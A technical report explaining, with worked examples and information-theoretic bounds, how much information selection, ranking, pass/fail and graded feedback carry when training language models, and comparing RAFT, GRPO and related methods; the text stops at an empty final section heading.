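# Picking Winners or Grading Every Output: How Much Information AI Training Feedback Carries

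## The kinds of feedback a model can be trained on

After a language model is trained on a large body of text, its developers usually train it further on feedback. The model writes several answers to a prompt, an **evaluator** judges them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make answers like the favoured ones more likely. The evaluator may be a person, a reward model trained to predict people's judgements, a language model with marking instructions, or a program that compares the final answer with a known one. Some evaluators only pick the best answer in a batch, while others score every answer. Employers face a similar choice when they pay by rank (a tournament) or by each worker's own result (a contract). The choice matters in training because every answer takes computation and every judgement takes time or money.

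In this report, an **output** is one complete response to one prompt, including any reasoning the model writes. The **policy** is the model viewed as a probability distribution over the possible outputs for each prompt. A **group** is the set of K outputs that the policy produces for the same prompt and the evaluator judges together.

### One prompt, four outputs

Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue, and the policy writes four outputs, A, B, C and D. Their true scores, which an infallible evaluator would give them, are 9, 8, 3 and 2 on a scale of 1 to 10. The form of the feedback determines what the learner finds out about these scores.

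In **selection-based feedback**, the evaluator names only the best output, in this case A. This feedback shows that A beat the other three, but not that B was nearly as good or that C and D were poor. Scores of 9, 1, 1 and 1 would have produced the same feedback.

**Ranking feedback** gives the order A, B, C, D. This shows that B came second, but not how far apart the outputs are. B is one point below A and C is five points below B, but each gap appears as a single step. Four excellent outputs a tenth of a point apart could produce the same ranking.

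With pass/fail marks and a pass mark of 5, A and B pass and C and D fail. The marks show the wide gap between B and C but not the narrow gaps between A and B or between C and D. The results depend on where the evaluator sets the pass mark. At 9 only A passes, and at 10 all four fail, so the learner cannot tell them apart. Unlike a pick or a ranking, pass/fail marks can show whether the group as a whole was any good.

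Finally, the evaluator can report the scores 9, 8, 3 and 2. This is **graded feedback**, of which pass/fail is the coarsest case. Anyone with the scores can work out the pick, the ranking and the pass/fail results, but not the reverse. Scores still aren't always best, because a real evaluator, unlike the one in this example, is fallible. An evaluator in a strict mood may take two points off everything, which changes all four scores and, with a pass mark of 7, fails B, but leaves the pick and the ranking unchanged.

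### Two situations that share the name "selection"

In the example, the evaluator reads all four outputs, and the feedback is the choice of A. The learner can use the fact that B, C and D lost to A. A different situation often goes by the same name. A system produces or considers several candidates and puts one into use, and the evaluator sees only that one. If the system shows D, the user scores it 2. The learner then knows D's exact score, but not that another output would have scored 9. It can't treat A, B and C as having lost to D, because nobody has judged them.

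Researchers call this second arrangement **bandit feedback**, after the gambler who learns only what the slot machine he played pays out. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) addresses learning from old records of such scores. It describes these records as biased, because outputs the old system favoured appear too often, and incomplete, because outputs it passed over have no scores. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (2016), the learner produces one translation and receives a judgement of that translation only. Such a judgement is easier and faster to obtain than a corrected translation, but the paper says the method is not expected to beat training on full information. In *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026), an algorithm picks one of several language models to answer each prompt and observes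 only that model's reward, so it gathers the most evidence about the models it picks often.

In this report, "selection-based feedback" means that the choice itself is the feedback. If an evaluator instead scores only the output in use, the difficulty is that the other outputs have no scores, and finer grading does not solve this.

### Bits, entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured the information in a message by the logarithm of the number of equally likely messages the sender could have chosen. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the **bit**, short for "binary digit". The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers are equally likely. If the learner has no idea which of A, B, C and D is best, the evaluator's pick carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

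Usually the learner has some idea. Say it already gives A a one-half chance of being the best, B a quarter, and C and D an eighth each. **Entropy** extends Shannon's measure to such uneven cases. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so that surprising events carry more, and the entropy is the average over all the events:

H = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits.

The pick now carries a quarter of a bit less information than before, because the learner could already partly predict it. Entropy is highest when all possibilities are equally likely and falls to zero when one is certain, as Murphy (2006) explains in *Information theory*.

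Entropy measures how uncertain a message is, and a message can be uncertain because it is noisy. What a trainer cares about is **mutual information**, the average number of bits by which seeing the feedback reduces uncertainty about what the evaluator wants. Suppose the evaluator wants either brief answers or thorough ones, and the learner thinks both equally likely: one bit of uncertainty. The evaluator compares a brief output with a thorough one and picks, but slips one time in four. After a pick for the brief output the learner believes in "brief" with probability ¾, and a belief split ¾ to ¼ has an entropy of 0.81 bits. So

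mutual information = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits.

The pick has an entropy of one bit, and about four-fifths of that is noise. (Murphy gets the same 0.19 bits for how much we learn about whether a whole number from 1 to 8 is prime by finding out whether it is even.) The information the pick carries depends on the outputs on offer as well as the evaluator's care. If both outputs had been equally thorough, the pick would have carried no information about the taste for brevity.

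The last of the four quantities compares two distributions. The **KL divergence** (for Kullback and Leibler) of p from q is the sum of p × log₂(p/q) over all possibilities. It gives the extra bits per message that someone pays for encoding messages on the assumption that they follow q when they really follow p. Take a policy that wrote brief answers half the time before training and writes them nine times in ten afterwards. The divergence of the new policy from the old is

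0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits.

Exchanging the two policies gives 0.74, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Trainers subtract a penalty proportional to the policy's divergence from the model it started as, either from the reward or from the training objective, to keep its outputs among those the reward model scores accurately. Inaccurate scoring is much less of a concern when the evaluator is a program applying a fixed rule, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) drops the penalty for this reason.

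### From a score to a training step

Bits measure what the feedback could tell an ideal learner. The algorithms in use turn feedback into a change of parameters by a cruder route, the **policy gradient**. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives its general shape:

change in parameters ∝ weight × ∇ log π(output | prompt).

Here π is the probability the policy gives to the output, and ∇ log π is the direction in which moving the parameters makes that output more likely. The size of the weight determines how far they move, and a negative weight reverses the direction, making the output less likely.

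Using the raw score as the weight works badly. Every score in the example is positive, so training makes even D, which scored 2, more likely whenever the policy samples it. Trainers therefore subtract a **baseline**, typically an estimate of the average score, and use the difference, called the **advantage**, as the weight. The mean of 9, 8, 3 and 2 is 5.5, so with that baseline D's weight becomes −3.5.

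A toy policy shows what this achieves. Suppose it can write only A, B, C or D, each with probability ¼, and has one adjustable number per output, where raising A's number makes A more likely and the others less likely. The gradient on A's number is then +0.75 when the policy samples A and −0.25 when it samples anything else. With raw scores as weights, the push on A's number is 9 × 0.75 = 6.75 if the policy samples A, and −2, −0.75 or −0.5 if it samples B, C or D. With advantages as weights, the pushes are 2.625, −0.625, 0.625 and 0.875. Both sets average 0.875, so on average the policy learns the same thing. But the variance of the push from a single sample falls from 11.8 to 1.3, so the trainer needs about a ninth as many samples to estimate the average push on A's number with the same precision. Lambert explains that the average stays the same because ∇ log π averages to zero under the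 policy's own probabilities, so a baseline that does not depend on the sampled output cancels out.

Where should the baseline come from? Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, trains a second model to predict the reward, and for language models that second model is often about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model, replaced it with something much cheaper. Its method, **group relative policy optimization** or **GRPO**, samples a group of outputs for each prompt (64 in that work), scores them all, and takes the group's own mean as the baseline. The four outputs get

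+3.5, +2.5, −2.5 and −3.5,

and every token (word or piece of a word) in an output receives that output's advantage. Strictly, the group mean includes the very output whose advantage it helps to compute, which breaks the condition for an unbiased baseline. The damage is slight. If one averages only the other three scores, A's advantage becomes 9 − 4.33 = 4.67, and all four advantages grow by the same factor of 4/3, which a change of step size absorbs.

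The same subtraction works on any feedback that one can write as numbers, and it makes the losses from the coarser kinds visible:

| Feedback, written as a reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: 9, 8, 3, 2 | +3.5 | +2.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| Ranks: 4, 3, 2, 1 | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Pass/fail at 5: 1, 1, 0, 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Best picked: 1, 0, 0, 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

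The pattern within a row matters, but its overall size matters little because the step size can compensate for it. In the bottom row, output B gets the same downward push as D, even though B is very good.

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. For the four outputs this is 3.04, and the advantages become roughly +1.15, +0.82, −0.82 and −1.15. Division puts all prompts on one scale, but it can also magnify small differences. A group that scored 6, 6, 6 and 5 has a standard deviation of only 0.43, so its last output gets −1.73, a stronger push than D's −1.15, even though it scored only one point below the others. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this a difficulty bias, because with right-or-wrong rewards it gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves. The variant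 it proposes, Dr. GRPO, leaves the division out. Lambert has reservations, because a prompt on which only one or two outputs succeed may be especially worth learning from, and Dr. GRPO reduces its weight. Algebra alone can't settle which prompts deserve emphasis. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that for right-or-wrong rewards the standard deviation is exactly the size of the training update, so the choice of whether to divide by it matters a great deal.

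When all the scores in a group are the same, every advantage is zero, with or without the division, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update on that step. This happens often. In the training runs of *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), with eight outputs per prompt, easy prompts produced a usable update on an average of 5.26 steps per run, and prompts in the hardest group on only 2.14.

### Where each kind is in use

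The simplest use of selection is to sample many outputs, keep the good ones and fine-tune the model to imitate them. In policy-gradient terms, the kept outputs have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0. B is no longer penalized for ranking second, but the bad outputs aren't penalized either, which *DeepSeekMath* notes as a difference from GRPO.

Preference comparisons are the usual feedback for tasks with no right answer, such as writing a poem or choosing a tone. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* surveys the ways of collecting them. Raters may compare two answers side by side, with or without the option of a tie, choose one answer from many (the default for image generators), or give a single answer a thumbs up or down. Some interfaces also ask how much better the winner is, and an early one at Anthropic used an eight-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".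 According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the result to a chosen and a rejected output before training and stores any other ratings separately. Much of the information raters supply therefore never reaches the model. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) notes that KTO, a training method for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, learns from the thumbs down as well.

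For mathematics and programming, developers mostly rely on automatic checks. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* uses a typically simple rule, giving a reward of 1 if the output contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Rubric scores are used for tasks such as a medical explanation or a long report, which have no single right answer but do have recognisable merits. An evaluator, usually a language model, checks the output against a written list of criteria and adds up the points, so the feedback is close to the scores of 9, 8, 3 and 2 in the example.

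These categories describe the feedback an evaluator gives, which may differ from what the policy receives. For example, a reward model learns from pairwise comparisons to score outputs, so that a larger gap between two scores means a higher probability that people prefer the higher-scoring one. It then scores every output the policy produces, and GRPO uses those scores as grades even though people only compared outputs.

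## How many bits each kind of feedback can carry

An evaluator with N possible messages can convey at most log₂ N bits by sending one of them. To see why, write T for the target (whatever the evaluator wants) and F for the feedback. Mutual information is symmetric: seeing the feedback reduces uncertainty about the target by exactly as much as knowing the target would reduce uncertainty about the feedback. So

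I(T; F) = H(F) − H(F | T) ≤ H(F) ≤ log₂ N,

where H(F | T) is the uncertainty about the feedback that remains for someone who knows the target. The first inequality holds because that remainder can't be negative, and the second because entropy is highest when all N messages are equally likely. The learner has the outputs in front of it throughout, so all these quantities are for a given group of outputs.

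What remains is to count the messages for a group of K outputs:

- An evaluator who picks the best output has K messages, so the limit is log₂ K bits.
- An evaluator who names the best m outputs without ordering them has "K choose m" messages, or K!/(m!(K − m)!). Four outputs contain six possible pairs, and log₂ 6 = 2.6.
- A full ranking without ties has K candidates for first place, K − 1 for second and so on, which gives K! messages and log₂ K! bits.
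- Pass/fail marks double the number of messages with each output. There are 2ᴷ, so the limit is K bits.
- Grades on a scale of L levels have Lᴷ combinations and a limit of K log₂ L bits.

| Limit in bits | 4 outputs | 16 outputs | 64 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Name the better half, unordered | 2.6 | 13.7 | 60.7 |
| Full ranking | 4.6 | 44.3 | 296 |
| Pass/fail marks | 4 | 16 | 64 |
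| Ten-level grades | 13.3 | 53.2 | 213 |

Doubling the number of outputs in a group adds only one bit to the information that picking the best one can carry, but it doubles the limit for pass/fail marks and grades. Selecting the better half of 64 outputs, instead of a single winner, can convey nearly as much as 64 pass/fail marks, though it mainly leaves out how many outputs were good. A ranking can carry more information than ten-level grades once the group reaches 25 outputs, because many of the outputs must then share a grade.

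The limit does not depend on the length of the output. A mark on a 5,000-token solution carries at most one bit, as does a mark on a single word. If the evaluator instead marks each of 20 steps in the solution, there are 2²⁰ possible messages, so the limit rises to 20 bits.

### From feedback to update

The training algorithm turns the feedback into an update, U, to the policy's parameters. The **data-processing inequality** implies that U cannot contain more information about the target than the feedback does.

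Let D be everything the algorithm works from, namely the outputs and the feedback on them. The algorithm may also make random choices, such as the order in which it processes the prompts, but these have no connection with the target. Someone who already has D therefore learns nothing more about the target from U, so I(T; U | D) = 0. The information in two things together equals the information in one of them plus whatever the other adds, and we can split the information in D and U either way:

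I(T; D, U) = I(T; D) + I(T; U | D) = I(T; D)

I(T; D, U) = I(T; U) + I(T; D | U).

The two right-hand sides are equal, and I(T; D | U) can't be negative, so I(T; U) ≤ I(T; D).

D includes both the outputs and the feedback, but only the feedback adds information about the target. The policy generated the outputs before the evaluator judged them, using only information the policy already contained. D therefore adds at most log₂ N bits.

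According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a calculation preserves all the information if it is one-to-one, meaning that different inputs always give different results. GRPO's calculation is not quite one-to-one. Four pass/fail marks have 16 possible patterns, but four passes and four fails both produce an update of zero, so there are at most 15 distinguishable updates. If all 16 patterns are equally likely, the update retains 3.875 of the 4 bits.

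Feedback can carry only a few bits even when the gradient has billions of coordinates. Suppose a single output receives a reward of 1 or 0, and the baseline is ½. The trainer can compute the whole vector ∇ log π for that output before anyone has judged it. The reward determines only whether the trainer adds half of this vector, times the step size, to the parameters or subtracts it. Only two updates are possible, so the reward conveys at most one bit. For a group of K outputs, the update is a weighted sum of K vectors that the trainer could compute beforehand, and the feedback supplies the weights.

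The coordinates do contain a lot of information, but it is about what the policy happened to write. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) regard most of it as noise. They measure the useful part, which is in the rewards, as K × H(R) bits per prompt, where H(R) is the entropy of one reward. The AI company Thinking Machines makes a similar count in *LoRA Without Regret*, an article about training small add-on matrices instead of the whole model. The company trained on about 10,000 math problems with 32 outputs each. At one bit per output, the run supplied about 320,000 bits, while the smallest add-on for that model had 3 million adjustable numbers.

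### Why real feedback falls short of the limit

A pass/fail mark carries a full bit only if the learner thinks a pass and a fail equally likely. On a hard prompt it doesn't. Suppose one output in ten passes, and the learner can't tell in advance which. A pass then carries log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, but a fail carries only log₂(10/9) = 0.15, and fails are nine times as common. The average is the **binary entropy** of the pass rate p:

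h(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)) = 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 bits.

A pass/fail mark carries at most 0.47 bits when the chance of passing, p, is 0.1 or 0.9, and at most 0.08 bits when p is 0.01. Four marks at p = 0.1 therefore carry at most 1.88 bits, slightly less than the 2-bit limit for picking the best of four outputs. On harder prompts, the pick can carry much more information than the marks, provided that the evaluator can tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. If it can't, its choice among four failures is random and carries no information.

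Marks also carry less information when the learner can partly predict one from another. Suppose two outputs use the same method, and the learner expects each to pass half the time but their marks to agree nine times in ten. The first mark carries one bit, and the second adds only h(0.1) = 0.47 bits. Grades carry less information when evaluators don't use the whole scale. If nearly every output gets a 7 or an 8, a ten-level grade carries about one bit instead of 3.3.

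Noise lowers the information further, as in the earlier choice between a brief and a thorough output, and finer scales leave more room for noise. If an evaluator reports the true grade, one grade above it, or one grade below it, each with probability one third, then log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of each grade are noise, ignoring the ends of the scale. At most 1.74 of the 3.32 bits are therefore about the target.

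Even a careful evaluator gives noisy marks if it sees too little. *ContextRL* (2026), which deals with models that handle both images and text, points out that even the best possible automatic checker will make mistakes unless the material it is given settles whether an output is correct. The data-processing inequality applies here too, since a mark can't contain more information about correctness than the material it is based on. A checker given only the final answer can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess.

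### Problems with a single correct answer

For a mathematics problem with one correct final answer, K pass/fail marks carry far fewer than K bits, even when the checker makes no mistakes. Suppose four outputs end in the answers 12, 12, 15 and 20. The two that end in 12 must receive the same mark, and two different answers can't both pass. Only four patterns of marks are possible: 12 is right, 15 is right, 20 is right, or none of them is. The four marks therefore carry at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

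In general, a group with M distinct answers has M + 1 possible patterns of marks, so the marks carry at most **log₂(M + 1)** bits. M can't exceed K, so the limit for 64 outputs is log₂ 65 = 6.02 bits, compared with 64 by the cruder count. This is almost the same as the 6-bit limit for a pick, because marks of this kind either identify one answer as right or show that none is.

So K × H(R) is too high for these problems, because it adds up the marks as though they were independent. With 32 outputs per problem, as in the Thinking Machines run, the limit is log₂ 33 = 5.04 bits per problem, and the total drops from 320,000 bits to about 50,000. The correction supports the company's argument that a small add-on has more than enough room for the information.

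How close the marks come to the limit depends on what the learner already believes. If it assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to the four answers in a group, and 0.2 to all of them being wrong, the marks carry 2.12 bits on average, close to the limit of log₂ 5 = 2.32. But if it considers every whole number from 0 to 999 equally likely, four different guesses are almost certain to all be wrong, and the marks carry only 0.046 bits on average.

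In the preprint *Verification with Transfer*, whose proofs are mostly machine-checked, Yueksel (2026) calculates how long this kind of blind search takes. Suppose there are 2ᵏ equally likely answers, and the checker can only accept or reject a complete one. With n checks, the learner can test n answers and then guess one more, so its chance of success is at most (n + 1)/2ᵏ. Guaranteeing success takes 2ᵏ − 1 checks, or 1,023 for a 10-bit answer. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to find the same answer, because each would eliminate half the remaining possibilities whatever the reply, whereas rejecting a complete answer eliminates only that answer.

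Yueksel shows that each well-chosen bit of information from elsewhere halves the number of answers left to check. Three such bits, perhaps from solving easier related problems, reduce the 1,023 checks to 127.

### A correct example from outside

If a textbook or an expert supplies the correct answer, and the learner had given that answer a probability of p, the example carries **log₂(1/p)** bits. This amount grows as problems get harder, from 3.32 bits at p = 0.1 to 9.97 bits at p = 0.001. Over the same range of pass rates, the average information in a pass/fail mark falls from 0.47 to 0.011 bits.

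The formula also covers prompts with many correct outputs. Suppose the supplied example is drawn from the policy's distribution restricted to the correct outputs, whose total probability is p. The restriction raises each correct output's probability from π to π/p, a factor of 1/p, so the KL divergence of the restricted distribution from the policy is exactly log₂(1/p). This equals the mutual information as long as the learner's predictions of supplied examples, made without information about the target, match the policy's distribution.

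A real expert's solution will differ from the policy's own outputs and contain further bits about the expert's wording and habits, which may have nothing to do with correctness. Morris and colleagues observe that a demonstration comes with no reward to show which of its features matter, so the learner has to treat every token as equally informative.

The advantage of a supplied example also depends on someone else having done the search. A trainer who looks for a correct output by sampling from the policy needs 1/p attempts on average. At p = 0.001 that is 1,000 outputs, typically one pass and 999 fails. The pass carries 9.97 bits and the fails together add 1.44, for a total of 11.4 bits. That is 0.0114 bits per output, which equals h(0.001), the average information in a pass/fail mark at that pass rate. If the trainer then fine-tunes only on the successful output, the learner does not get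 the 1.44 bits from the fails.

### Bits per judgement and per minute

Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, stress that bits are only a means to reward for this kind of learner, so how hard they are to acquire also matters. Taking that difficulty into account can reverse the ranking of the schemes.

For the same group of four outputs, a pick counts as one judgement, pass/fail marks or grades count as one judgement per output, and a ranking counts as five, because five pairwise comparisons are enough to sort four outputs. The times used here are invented for illustration. After reading all four outputs, the evaluator needs 5 seconds to choose the best one or a minute to rank them. Each pass/fail mark takes 10 seconds and each grade takes 45 seconds. Reading takes 2 seconds per output if the outputs are short and a minute if they are long.

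| Four outputs | Bits per group | Bits per judgement | Bits per minute, short outputs | Bits per minute, long outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best | 2 | 2 | 9.2 | 0.5 |
| Full ranking | 4.6 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| Pass/fail marks | 4 | 1 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| Ten-level grades | 13.3 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 1.9 |

Picking a winner provides the fewest bits per group of outputs, but when the outputs are short it provides the most per minute, because the evaluator can make several picks in the time it takes to grade one group. When the outputs are long, the evaluator spends most of the time reading, so it is better to collect as much information as possible from each one. All the figures are upper limits, and noise would lower some more than others.

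*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports times for seven simpler tasks done by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker either gave numerical answers or compared items in pairs. In the figures first published, comparing was faster in every task. The median time for judging distances between cities was 84 seconds with comparisons and 305 with numerical estimates. For advertising taglines, it was 251 seconds with comparisons and 342 with numerical ratings. These times cover whole tasks, not single judgements, and no worker had to read a language model's output, so they can't replace the invented numbers above.

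Asking people for numerical estimates can produce worse comparisons than asking them to compare directly. In the same experiments, Shah and colleagues converted workers' distance estimates into comparisons, and 46% of these were wrong, against 17% of the comparisons that workers made directly. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which applies only to processing data already in hand. People who compare two distances do not first estimate each one and then subtract, so their comparisons are new data and can contain information that their estimates lack. Although a comparison carries at most one bit, scores do not necessarily have a large advantage. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) proved that under standard models the error shrinks at the same rate with scores as with comparisons, apart from constant factors.

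If the evaluator is a program, its time hardly matters. *DUET* (2026), a method for dividing a token budget among prompts, treats generating the outputs as most of the computation in a training step. The relevant measure is then bits per output. Picking one winner from K outputs gives at most (log₂ K)/K bits per output, which falls from 0.5 with four outputs to 0.09 with 64. Pass/fail marks can carry much more if the outputs pass or fail independently, because each mark then carries up to h(p) bits regardless of group size. On a problem with a single correct answer, however, 64 marks also carry at most 0.09 bits per output.

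## Training only on the chosen outputs

The simplest way to use selection is to train the policy to imitate the chosen outputs. In each round, the policy generates K outputs for each prompt, and the trainer keeps either the best one or every one that passes and discards the rest. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of the kept outputs, just as it would for examples written by a person. The updated policy generates the outputs for the next round.

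Researchers usually call this **rejection-sampling fine-tuning**. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studies a version named RAFT, which keeps the highest-scoring outputs in each group, typically all those that pass. **Expert iteration** is a broader name for alternating between searching for better outputs and training the policy to imitate them. The simplest search is to sample outputs and filter them. A related method, STaR, restarts from the original model in every round and generates only one output per problem. On difficult problems, it gives the model the answer and asks for the reasoning. **Best-of-K distillation** trains the policy until a single output is about as good as the best of K outputs was before training, which avoids sampling K outputs every time someone uses the model.

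### What the losers would have added

Picking the best of K outputs multiplies each output's probability by K × uᴷ⁻¹, where u is the fraction of the policy's outputs that score below it. This assumes that scores are continuous, so that no two outputs tie. An output is chosen if the other K − 1 in its group all score lower, which has probability uᴷ⁻¹, and it could occupy any of the K places in the group, which gives the factor of K. With K = 4, the policy's best output becomes four times as likely, and its median output half as likely.

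The KL divergence of the winners' distribution from the policy is the average logarithm of this factor among winners. Since ln u averages −1/K among winners,

KL = ln K + (K − 1) × (−1/K) = ln K − (K − 1)/K.

Natural logarithms give the result in **nats**, each equal to 1.44 bits. For K = 4, the divergence is 0.64 nats, or 0.92 bits. A real policy may write the same output twice, which leaves fewer distinct outputs to choose from. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper limit on the divergence.

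The same formula measures how much information the winner alone can give the learner about the evaluator's preferences, assuming that the evaluator makes no mistakes and that the learner initially assigns every output in a group the same probability of being the best. The learner's predicted distribution for the winner is then the policy's own output distribution. Mutual information is the average divergence from this prediction of the winner's actual distribution given the evaluator's preferences, so it equals 0.92 bits at K = 4. A learner that sees all four outputs and which one was picked gets log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so discarding the three losers loses 1.08 bits. The figures in the table below are calculated from these assumptions, not measured in training runs.

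| Outputs in the group | Bits from the pick and all outputs | Bits from the winner alone | Bits lost with the losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.65 | 1.35 |
| 64 | 6 | 4.58 | 1.42 |

The losers are informative because they show what the evaluator chose the winner over. If a cheerful output wins, the evaluator may like cheerfulness, or all four outputs may have been cheerful. Without the losers, at most 1.44 bits per group are lost, so the loss matters most in small groups. In a pair, the usual unit of preference data, the winner alone carries just over a quarter of the information. Larger groups, however, give a fallible evaluator more chances to pick an overrated output.

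### Why successes alone can be enough

With pass/fail rewards, throwing away the failures need not change the average training step at all. The pass rate p is the sum of π(output) over all outputs that pass. Its gradient is the average, over outputs sampled from the policy, of

reward × ∇ log π(output | prompt),

where the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The failures drop out because their reward is zero. If the trainer takes one step on freshly sampled outputs and divides the total by K, fine-tuning on the successes is an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) accordingly classes RAFT-type methods as policy-gradient methods with a reward of 1 or 0.

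Training on failures alone gives the same average. Replacing the rewards 1 and 0 with 0 and −1 subtracts 1 from every reward, and a constant baseline cancels out of the average. Suppose A and B pass in the earlier toy policy, which writes A, B, C or D with equal probability. The table gives the pushes on the four adjustable numbers, in the order A, B, C, D.

| Output sampled | Successes only | Failures only | Both, with a baseline of ½ |
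|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | none | +0.375, −0.125, −0.125, −0.125 |
| B | −0.25, +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 | none | −0.125, +0.375, −0.125, −0.125 |
| C | none | +0.25, +0.25, −0.75, +0.25 | +0.125, +0.125, −0.375, +0.125 |
| D | none | +0.25, +0.25, +0.25, −0.75 | +0.125, +0.125, +0.125, −0.375 |
| Average | +0.125, +0.125, −0.125, −0.125 | the same | the same |

The failures reduce noise through the baseline. Summed over the four numbers, the variance of a single sample's push is 0.31 with successes only and 0.125 with the baseline, so the trainer needs 40% as many samples for the same precision. If only A passes, the baseline drops to ¼ and the trainer needs two-thirds as many samples. On very hard prompts the baseline is close to zero, so failures hardly help.

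The individual rows also show how training on successes can reduce variety. When the policy happens to write A, the update lowers B, although B also passes. The policy then writes A more often, which leads to more updates that raise A. When the policy writes C and fails, the update raises A and B equally, but it also raises D, which is just as wrong.

### What breaks the equivalence

Some trainers divide each prompt's update by its number of successes, or keep only one passing output per prompt. Every solved prompt then counts equally, however many of its outputs passed. The average step on a prompt becomes the gradient of p multiplied by

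(1 − (1 − p)ᴷ) / p,

where the numerator is the chance that at least one output passes. With eight outputs, the factor is 5.7 at p = 0.1 and 1.1 at p = 0.9. The direction for each single prompt survives, but the sum over all prompts leans towards the hard ones.

Sampling takes a lot of compute, so trainers usually update the policy several times on each batch. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that produced the outputs. Plain fine-tuning doesn't correct for this and keeps raising the probability of the chosen outputs, however likely they have already become. The usual correction, **importance weighting**, multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was sampled.

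These ratios can become very large or very small, and **clipping** limits their effect on the update. Once the ratio for a rewarded token passes a ceiling, commonly 1.2, that token stops contributing to the update. Clipping makes training more stable, but it removes part of the gradient, so the average step is no longer exactly the policy gradient.

### RAFT against GRPO

Xiong and colleagues tested how much the failed outputs matter. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on problems from a collection of about 860,000, with four outputs per problem, and measured average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. Their RAFT++ adds importance weighting and clipping to RAFT. Reinforce is the basic policy gradient method, here with a reward of +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail.

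| Accuracy in % | Trained on | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Successes | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Successes | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | Successes and failures | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | Both, in groups with mixed results | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | Both, in groups with mixed results | 56.4 | 28.5 |

On Qwen, correcting for old samples with importance weighting and clipping gained 3.8 points over plain RAFT, while moving from RAFT++ to GRPO, which also trains on the failures, gained 0.2. The results have no margins of error, so the 0.2-point difference is best treated as a tie. Importance weighting without clipping did worse than plain RAFT, so it helped only when combined with clipping.

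Using failures carelessly was worse than ignoring them. On Llama, Reinforce finished 3.4 points behind RAFT++. Xiong and colleagues found that most of the harm came from prompts on which all four outputs failed, and removing those prompts gave the largest improvement. The variance argument may explain this. Using rewards of +1 and −1 is equivalent to subtracting a fixed baseline of ½ from 0/1 rewards and doubling the result. That baseline is far too high for a hard prompt, where nearly every output fails and has its probability pushed down at full strength. If all outputs have gradients of similar length, this scheme is noisier than training on successes alone whenever fewer than one output in four passes.

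But that can't be the whole explanation, because subtracting the group's mean also reduces an all-fail group's update to zero, yet it did not improve the reward in the same experiments. Dividing by the standard deviation also added little. The more secure finding is that Reinforce-Rej, which drops groups whose outputs all pass or all fail, did as well as GRPO.

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 rounds and then fell behind. The entropy of its outputs also dropped much sooner than GRPO's. When Xiong and colleagues raised the clipping ceiling from 1.2 to 1.28 on Llama, entropy stayed higher and the later results improved. Some of the lost variety therefore came from clipping rather than from leaving out failed outputs.

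Xiong and colleagues also suggest that a wrong final answer is too coarse a reason to penalize a whole output. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) supports this. It describes fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate 19,000 solutions from an existing dataset, all of which ended in wrong answers. On a set of competition problems, the fine-tuned model scored about 32 percentage points higher than the standard instruction-tuned model of the same size. Imitating correct solutions was better by 5 to 10%, but the wrong ones evidently contained many steps worth learning, such as checking one's work and trying another approach.

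Failures that the trainer treats as failures also differ in how much a model learns from them. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that during one critical phase of training, an additional wrong example could raise accuracy ten times as much as an additional right one. In its survey of earlier work, *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reports that near misses are much more useful than random errors. A pass/fail mark does not show which failures were near misses.

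### Training only on the failures

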